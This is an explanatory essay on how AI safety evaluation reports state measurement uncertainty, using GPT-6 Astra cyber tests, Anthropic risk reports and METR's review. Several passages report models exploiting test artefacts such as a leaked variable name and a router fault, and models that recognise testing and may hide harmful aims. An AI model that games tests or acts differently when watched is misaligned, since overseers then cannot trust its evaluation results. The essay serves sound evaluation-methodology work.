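# How AI Safety Evaluation Reports Should State Measurement Uncertainty and Confidence

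## What an evaluation report claims and how the claim can be wrong

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, and count how often it succeeds. Developers run many of these tests themselves before releasing a model. Government bodies and private firms run others, but they depend on developers to volunteer access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) links that dependence to short testing windows and limited connections to the models.

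The results reach the public in two main kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, safeguards and known limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, came out with the model on 3 September 2026 and covers topics ranging from chatbot replies to teenagers to attacks on web browsers. OpenAI revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

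In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues from tests and other evidence to an overall level of risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. For each threat, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement.

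Much of the argument in both documents concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said that extra safeguards apply. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, start to finish, given only a general goal. Anthropic has several thresholds for weapons, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones.

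Neither company defines these thresholds as a score on a test. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed one. Someone therefore has to argue from the scores whether a model has crossed a threshold, and legislators now have an interest in the quality of that argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

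### From a score to a decision

The argument starts with a score on the tested tasks and moves to ability at that kind of task, then to real-world ability, then to risk, and finally to a decision. Each step can introduce a different error.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an experiment actually measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do with each other's papers. Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of a Western blot, a laboratory technique that shows how much of a given protein a sample contains. A blot can accurately show that treated cells contain less of the protein, but researchers who then write that the treatment suppresses its production are claiming more than they measured. The cells might be making as much of the protein as before and breaking it down faster.

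**From score to ability at this kind of task.** A high score is good evidence of an ability only if the test measures what it is supposed to measure, a property called construct validity. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the open question will pass the multiple-choice one, so a high score on the second is weak evidence of what they could recall unaided. Other mismatches are harder to spot. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) rank models. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test meant to measure bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. It is often the only bias score in a commercial release, so a developer who cites it as evidence of low bias may mostly be showing that the model reasons well.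 Test-makers can also end up measuring whatever a program can score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that checks only whether the model's calls to other software succeed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the formal study of construct validity to psychologists, who had to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

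A model that succeeds at a test task may not succeed at the same task in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its attempts. Repeating the test would add little, since the doubt is about whether the result would hold at a real firm. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists differences between the simulation and a real attack, including the lack of a security team watching the network and a setup error that gave the model a head start.

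Competent testers can also reach different conclusions at this step. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra attacked a hardened browser (one with extra defences), found unknown flaws and built a complete attack from them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, reports that the model consistently exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but made no successful attack on a "fully hardened" one. Because OpenAI's threshold concerns hardened systems, whether a model meets it depends heavily on which systems count as hardened.

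**From ability to risk.** Risk depends on the model's abilities, but also on who wants to attack, what access they have and what stands in their way. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its test, and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. To estimate the danger of the public version from those results, a reader also needs some measure of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI provides one by reporting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). That figure covers only the jailbreaks in the set, and real attackers will write others. For some threats, there are hardly any ability scores to start from. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication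 or autonomous AI development.

**From risk to decision.** The threshold may be in the wrong place. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how mutations change the way a human protein works, as a stand-in for more dangerous design work. Astra scored 0.40 against an "indicative threshold" of 0.60. OpenAI's staff chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and they write that setting it was difficult. Even if the 0.40 were exact, whether danger starts at 0.60 or 0.45 would still be a matter of judgement.

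### What the number is a measurement of

A measurand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Two different numbers from the same test can both be correct if they have different measurands. For example, on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of 156 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused. Here the choice of figure doesn't change how Astra compares with OpenAI's marker of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs, because both figures exceed it.

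The choice can matter much more. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at building a working attack for each flaw, and a grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success) checks for 16 stages of progress. The model gets credit for every stage it reaches in any of the five attempts, and full credit if a single attempt ends with it running code of its choice. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

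If the measurand is the score on this benchmark under these rules, very little uncertainty remains. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The grading could still be wrong, or the particular runs could have been lucky.

If the measurand is the score on tasks like these, the 100% is poor evidence. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the training data had included the test material or something close to it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and got in through that. So OpenAI's staff assembled 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 39.0% on this fresh set, against 5.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 100%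 to 39%. OpenAI describes the fresh results as rates of running arbitrary code, while the older score also gives credit for partial progress, and the newer flaws may be harder. An error statement for this measurand has to cover both the small sample, usually with a confidence interval (a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions), and whether the 20 flaws are typical.

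A security officer may care about a third quantity, the most that a skilled attacker could get from the model. Neither percentage is an upper bound on that. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. It can lead testers to underestimate a model but not to overestimate it, because a success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find a method that works.

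| Measurand | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | What the error statement has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Score on this benchmark | 100% on 41 known flaws | Variation between runs; grading mistakes |
| Score on tasks like these | 39.0% on 20 fresh flaws | The small sample; whether the flaws are typical; contamination |
| The most a skilled attacker could get | A complete attack on a hardened browser in expert-led tests | How much further better prompting, tools or training could take it |

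### Random error, systematic error and strength of evidence

If you step on a bathroom scale five times, the readings may differ by a few hundred grams. This scatter is random error, and averaging more readings reduces its effect. If thick carpet under the scale makes every reading two kilograms too low, that is systematic error. Averaging more readings then makes the result more precise, but it is still two kilograms too low.

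Benchmarks have the same weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce consistent scores but cover too little of what its makers wanted to test. OpenAI found a different kind of systematic error in a test in which models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one protein was always correct. The testers didn't tell the model this, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". More runs would not have removed the error, because the variable name would have leaked the same information each time.

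Whether a choice causes error, and what kind, depends on the quantity being measured. The choice of ExploitBench's 41 flaws causes no error in the score on ExploitBench itself, but it does cause error when that score is used to estimate performance on flaws in general. That error is partly random, because a different 41 flaws would have given a different result, and partly systematic, because all 41 are old enough for the model to have read about them.

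Likelihood and strength of evidence are also easy to confuse. A heating engineer who has taken a boiler apart and a neighbour who has heard it through the wall may both put the chance of a breakdown this winter at one in twenty. The engineer has much stronger evidence, so an odd noise that should greatly change the neighbour's estimate should barely change the engineer's.

Developers sometimes report a change in their uncertainty as a change in the level of risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This can be reasonable, because weaker evidence makes a bad outcome harder to rule out. But a reader who saw only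 the word "low" could not tell whether Anthropic had found more danger or had become less able to rule it out.

In August 2026, before the tests on Astra were finished, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. This statement describes the evidence but doesn't say how likely that level is. Someone who put the chance at 5% could have written it, and so could someone who put it at 70%. Evidence can be graded separately from likelihood. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a three-grade rubric for safety studies, whatever their findings. The bottom grade is for studies whose findings cannot reliably support the claim, the middle grade is for suggestive findings, and even the top grade allows at most "moderate confidence".

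### An invented evaluation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer tests a new model on 100 cyber tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a practice system. The tasks form 20 families of five. Tasks in the same family involve the same type of flaw, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve the rest. The model makes five attempts at each task, 500 in all, and succeeds in 240 of them, an average solve rate of 48%. The developer wants to know whether the model is below its capability threshold, which it has set at a solve rate of 60%.

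The model's score of 48% is 12 percentage points below the developer's 60% threshold. How well that margin supports the claim that the model is below the threshold depends on what the developer meant the 60% to measure. If it meant the solve rate on these 100 tasks, only extreme luck or bad grading could make the claim wrong. If it meant the solve rate on tasks of this kind, the uncertainty depends more on the 20 task families than on the 500 attempts, because the model might have done better on another 20 families. If it meant the solve rate a skilled attacker could get from the model, the attacker would need to raise the score by only a quarter to reach 60%.

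## How present reports state their uncertainty

The developer in the invented evaluation now has to report its 48% score. It could print only the score and the 60% threshold, or it could also tell readers how far off the score might be and why. Published guidance recommends the second, but what evaluators report varies a good deal, sometimes within one document.

### What the guidance asks for

Members of an international network of government AI institutes have written a series of posts on good practice in evaluation. In Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the federal industry department (ISED) proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. ISED reasons that readers seldom care about a percentage from one run on one set of questions, and that they want to know how the model would do on similar questions.

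ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. By the same method, the interval for a model that answers 87 correctly runs from 79% to 92%, and with that much overlap the difference between the two may be luck. Overlap is only a rough check, however, and if both models answered the same 100 questions, comparing them question by question can reveal smaller differences.

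The department describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with different but similar questions, which slightly overstates what the interval covers. The interval is an estimate of where the model's true success rate lies. A new set of 100 questions adds more random variation, so the new score would fall inside the original interval only about five times in six.

ISED gives no advice on tasks that come in families, like those in the invented evaluation. It asks evaluators to quantify only the error that comes from chance in the choice of questions, and to describe other sources of error in words. A model used as a grader may make mistakes that all lean one way, for example when counting refusals, so ISED asks evaluators to disclose automated grading and how much of it people checked. It also asks for the purpose of the test, the model version and settings, and any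 ties between evaluator and developer. Readers of a report that followed all this advice would still not know how many percentage points a poor grader might have added.

ISED accepts that evaluators must withhold some information. A set of questions about making weapons is dangerous in itself, a full account of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it, and a benchmark that appears online may end up in the next model's training data. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the width of an interval, which would give an attacker almost no help.

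The department describes its advice as consistent with, but broader than, NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated tests. Other schemes are more specialised. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers how developers report chemical and biological tests. Audit Cards, also from 2025, record who carried out an evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed the work. EvalCards are short, standardised summaries of a model's evaluations. Templates like these make reports easier to compare, though ISED warns that rigid ones may encourage gaming. For instance, an evaluator could fill in the confidence interval field with an interval that covers only the least important source of error.

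Developers have begun to write guidance too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, recommends how to design, run and report tests of how a model responds to requests that could lead to harm. Such a test might include a user innocently asking for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer carries a high risk. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. A careful report would name that set next to the claim, because the older model might score better on a different one.

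### What evaluators print

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's chart shades the range between each model's worst and best runs, and the caption gives the number of runs. Three older models had 15 runs each up to a budget of 10 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), but only 5 up to 100 million. Readers can therefore see that those models' results are less reliable above 10 million tokens.

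More runs tend to widen a band from worst to best, because every run is another chance of an extreme result, so a model with 5 runs can look steadier than one with 15. The band is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs. For the headline result of 3 successes in 10, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

Irregular gave its key results on GPT-6 Astra as single percentages. On FrontierCyber, its test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, Irregular measured success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did worst on the easy ones. Each group may contain so few challenges that this order is due to chance, or Irregular's difficulty ratings may not match what is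 hard for a model. An interval on each percentage would help readers choose between these explanations, which they need to do before treating the hard score as a sign of greater danger.

Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". That figure depends on the number of attempts, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will probably solve it at least once in ten attempts.

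Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which mainly concerns Claude Opus 4.6, includes a table with five lines of evidence on automated research, none with a confidence interval. The model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, or 47%. Since 21.24 is not a whole number, Anthropic presumably averaged several runs, which reduces the effect of chance in the attempts but not in the choice of problems. With only 45 problems, the success rate on similar problems could differ from 47% by up to about 15 percentage points.

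In another line of the table, the model scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks. The "rule-out threshold" was 0.6, so a lower score would have counted as evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic states that the threshold was based on the task designer's judgement. Because both the score and the threshold are uncertain, a reader can conclude very little from the 0.013 gap between them. Reporting an interval would not have made the test conclusive, because even a score of 0.59 would have been too close to the threshold to rule anything out with confidence.

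The only confidence rating in the table is for the pace of progress. Anthropic's best estimate was that its models had been improving at a steady exponential rate, but it added that "we have low confidence in this".

In the same report, Anthropic states its conclusions in words, and the wording differs between the summary and the body. It calls the risk from automated research "very low" in the summary and "low for the time being" in the body of the section. It also describes the model as "far from" being able to automate research fully in the summary, but as "not at (or very close to)" that point in the body. The second phrase is a weaker claim, because a model could be some way short of full automation without being far from it. The ratings for the three other threats in the report are "very low but not negligible" (twice) and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the last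 of these gives any indication of how strong the evidence is.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a finer vocabulary for likelihood than Anthropic had used before. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, meaning that a model has seriously harmful aims in most situations without anyone having noticed. It supports this judgement with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. One of the four claims rests on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. If a model can hide harmful aims from the tests, its predecessors may have done the same, and experience with them would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

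The August report also has sections on specific ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Naming a source of error is easier than estimating its size. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for doing only the former.

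Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic looked for it in transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant awareness of the test had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but finds little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved had it not suspected a test. The effect on the results could therefore be large or small. A model that suspects a test may refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have granted, or it may only word the same refusal differently.

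In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. This statement does not give a likelihood, but it is useful in practice because acting on it leads to more caution when evidence is weak. OpenAI treated its preliminary results as reason enough to step up tests of its safeguards and security controls, without first determining whether the model had reached that level.

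| Evaluation | Amount of testing | How it shows error | Words for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026, automated research | 45 hard software problems; 16 staff surveyed; other tests | Averages and single scores; one remark on confidence | "Very low" |
| OpenAI, August 2026, GPT-6 Astra | "Preliminary evaluations" | A note that testing continues | "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" |
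| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Three sets of tests, one with 22 challenges | Single percentages in the key results | "stronger offensive-cyber capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| AISI, April 2026, The Last Ones | 10 runs for the leading model | Band from worst run to best | "in 3 out of its 10 attempts" |
| AI Security Institute, December 2026, Zero Energy | 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra | Caveats, including a setup error | "in every completed run" |

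### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's February rating for automated research shows how much can depend on the design of one question. The threat is that AI models take over research and development so thoroughly that progress in some dangerous field speeds up faster than people can manage. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the field Anthropic knows best, and that this was enough to treat the risk from automated research in every field as low for now.

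Tests could no longer provide much support for the first step, because the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one set of research tasks and had slightly exceeded the rule-out threshold on another. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and its scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts).

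Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". The reasons staff gave were that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Anthropic had also recruited people from infrastructure and maintenance roles so that keen users would not dominate the sample, and it disclosed that some participants had used versions of the model other than the final one.

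METR, an independent evaluator, examined this section of the report with access to material Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was one in a million would both have picked that answer.

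Even if all 16 had immediately picked that answer, the survey could only have shown that each of them put the chance below one half, which is far from "very low". Asking 160 people would not have helped, because the answer options were too coarse. METR rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse options a significant one. It recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

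Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer from the one all 16 eventually chose. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic sent these messages only to the people whose answers implied more risk. Checking surprising answers is sensible, since people do misread questions, but if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. This kind of follow-up can therefore move the result only toward lower risk. METR adds that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

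One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the February report counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The report could add, in one more sentence, that five had first answered differently.

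Anthropic's report also mentioned only improvements to the scaffold, whereas the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. Respondents had therefore ruled out less than the report implied, since a model that falls short with modest improvements might do well with larger ones. METR expected Anthropic to correct both the wording and the count, and published a second version of its review on that assumption.

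The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety levels, and its opening explained that the answers would help to rule that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought that this could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that staff could judge the model's capabilities accurately, given its own experience with trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. The staff's estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

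The second step of the argument had two problems that a survey could not fix. If a model automated all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, it could greatly speed up AI progress without meeting the definition of full automation. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

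METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in the key fields, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated one of them. On Anthropic's published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It would also have asked for much more information, and might have raised some of its objections from "significant" to "critical".

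METR's review has separate columns for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with each claim. For the main conclusion, the entries are "Significant issue(s)", "Sufficient" and "Agree". For the claim that a lack of full automation is enough to make the risk low, METR entered "Uncertain" under agreement. A single overall grade would not have shown that METR agreed with the main conclusion but found significant issues in the reasoning for it.

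Months of public use are good evidence against something as conspicuous as the automation of a whole scientific field, but weaker evidence against something a company might keep to itself. Evidence from after a release also cannot have justified the release, though it can justify keeping the model on the market. In a parallel review of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) also relied partly on evidence from after release. It agreed with the rating "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

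METR was not fully independent in this work. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. METR disclosed the veto, as ISED asks evaluators to do with such relationships, and wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information. The veto gives METR's criticism some extra weight, because Anthropic had good reason to prefer a milder review but let this one be published.

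### A cyber range with a faulty router

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports a much stronger result and raises a different kind of doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network (or cyber range), in all 12 attempts. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

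GPT-6 Astra's reported success in "every completed run" covers 11 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers need to know about it to judge. Eleven successes in 11 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 100%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval to about 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives an interval of about 74% to 100%. These intervals cover only random variation between runs on this one network.

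More seriously, the network did not work as AISI had intended. A model was supposed to break into outward-facing machines first and then move inwards, but a mistake in the router's settings let it fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so reach protected services directly. AISI's technical report describes the fault and what it made possible, in a passage that Zorz quotes. The abstract warns that the models' safeguards were off but does not mention the router, so someone who reads only the abstract will think the test was harder than it was.

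AISI lists several other differences between the test and a real attack. It doesn't say how much each one affects the result, but for most of them a reader can work out whether the difference probably makes the result too high or too low.

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the success rate, compared with an attack on a real, well-defended network |
|---|---|
| Router fault gave access to internal services | Too high |
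| Safeguards in the models switched off | Too high for the public versions |
| Automated protection, but no people or AI responding to the attack | Too high |
| Some Windows protections for stored passwords switched off | Too high |
| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Too high for networks that are up to date |
| No cloud sign-in services, real users or old systems | Unclear: fewer defences, but also fewer weak spots |
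| No human helping the model, and a limited budget | Too low |

The last row in the table could offset some of the others. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

The router fault matters less for the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, though it presumably had the same shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't explain why the two newer models succeeded. They may, however, have been better at noticing and using it. The fault does weaken any claim that they could have completed the whole attack as AISI designed it, including the first break-in from outside.

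Disclosing the fault lets readers discount the result, but they have to guess by how much. AISI could measure the fault's effect by correcting the router and running the test again. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 more runs would cost roughly $2,000, plus staff time. If the model still succeeded in nearly all of them, the fault would have had little effect on the result. If it succeeded in only three or four, most of the original success rate would have come from the shortcut.

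## Sampling error: how many tasks and how many attempts

Twelve more runs on Zero Energy would still test only one network, whereas most evaluations have many tasks and a few attempts at each. The number of tasks and the number of attempts both affect how far off the score may be, but in different ways.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, has strongly influenced current practice. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions, so the test score is an estimate of the score on the whole set. The standard error is the standard deviation of that estimate across many repeated samples.

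### Variation between tasks and between attempts

A model's success rate varies by task, perhaps 90% on one and 10% on another. A test that happens to include more easy tasks will give a higher score. B denotes the variance of these success rates (the square of their standard deviation).

Chance variation between attempts at the same task also affects the score. On a task with success rate x, the result of one attempt has variance x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is 50% and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. W denotes the average of this variance across tasks.

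If testers make K attempts at each task and average the results, the contribution from luck falls to W/K, so the variance of a task's average is B + W/K. Averaging over n unrelated tasks then divides all of this by n:

standard error = √[(B + W/K) / n]

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the error. Adding attempts reduces only the part due to luck, and once W/K is small compared with B, further attempts barely reduce the error. Miller gives the example of a test whose questions have success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes W twice as large as B. Making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

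In the invented evaluation, the model makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks and scores 48%. The 100 task averages have a standard deviation of 0.40, so the standard error is 0.40/√100, or 4.0 percentage points. A tester who treated all 500 attempts as independent would get √(0.48 × 0.52/500), or 2.2 points. That would be correct for 500 unrelated tasks attempted once each, but this evaluation has only 100.

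These numbers are enough to work out B and W. The variance of a single attempt is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, and equals B + W. The variance of a five-attempt average is 0.40², or 0.16, and equals B + W/5. Solving these two equations gives a W of about 0.11 and a B of about 0.14. With one attempt per task, the standard error would have been 5.0 points. Five attempts reduce it to 4.0, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 3.7.

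Testers can also reduce luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and may just move the variation somewhere else. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, at zero temperature it will always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

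Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts in an experiment much like the invented one. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little random variation to average out. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The experiment used a fairly low temperature, and repetition would probably help more at higher ones.

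They still recommend two or three runs per problem, because one run can't separate luck from differences between problems. Beyond that, the best number of runs depends on cost, and their formula for it is √[(W/B) × (cost of a new task/cost of an attempt)]. On their problems, a second run becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. Zero Energy probably cost more to build than 88 runs at $168 each, or about $15,000. A dozen runs on it may therefore be good value, as long as nobody treats them as results from a dozen different networks.

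### The tested tasks or tasks like them

The formula above applies to the score on tasks of this kind. If the measurand is the score on the 100 tested tasks, B drops out, because those tasks are no longer treated as a sample. Only luck remains, and the standard error in the invented evaluation falls to √(0.11/500), or 1.5 points. The 2.2-point figure is therefore wrong for both measurands. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with real models. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about twice the correct width for the tested problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

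*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean.

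The NIST team compared ways of calculating intervals for 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The most common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar ones.

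The team also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are the sum of the AI model's ability and the question's easiness. The statistician assumes that easiness follows a bell curve across questions and estimates everything together, so answers from all 22 models help estimate how easy each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave scores similar to those from the simpler methods, but its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check, and an evaluator with one model and 20 families of tasks has much less data for checking them.

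The fitted statistical models also help testers decide whether to add questions or attempts to a test. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic results, the table results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. The table part would therefore benefit most from more questions, and the logic part from more attempts at each question. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

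Safety reports nearly always need generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a few cases in which only the fixed set matters, such as a driving-theory test with published questions.

### Tasks that come in families

Dividing by n assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Tasks in the same family are related, so a fifth task from one family adds less information than a task from a new family would.

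Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of tasks in the same family, the evaluator multiplies one task's distance from the overall average by the other's. The evaluator then sums these products, divides by the square of the total number of tasks, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If tasks in a family tend to be above or below average together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

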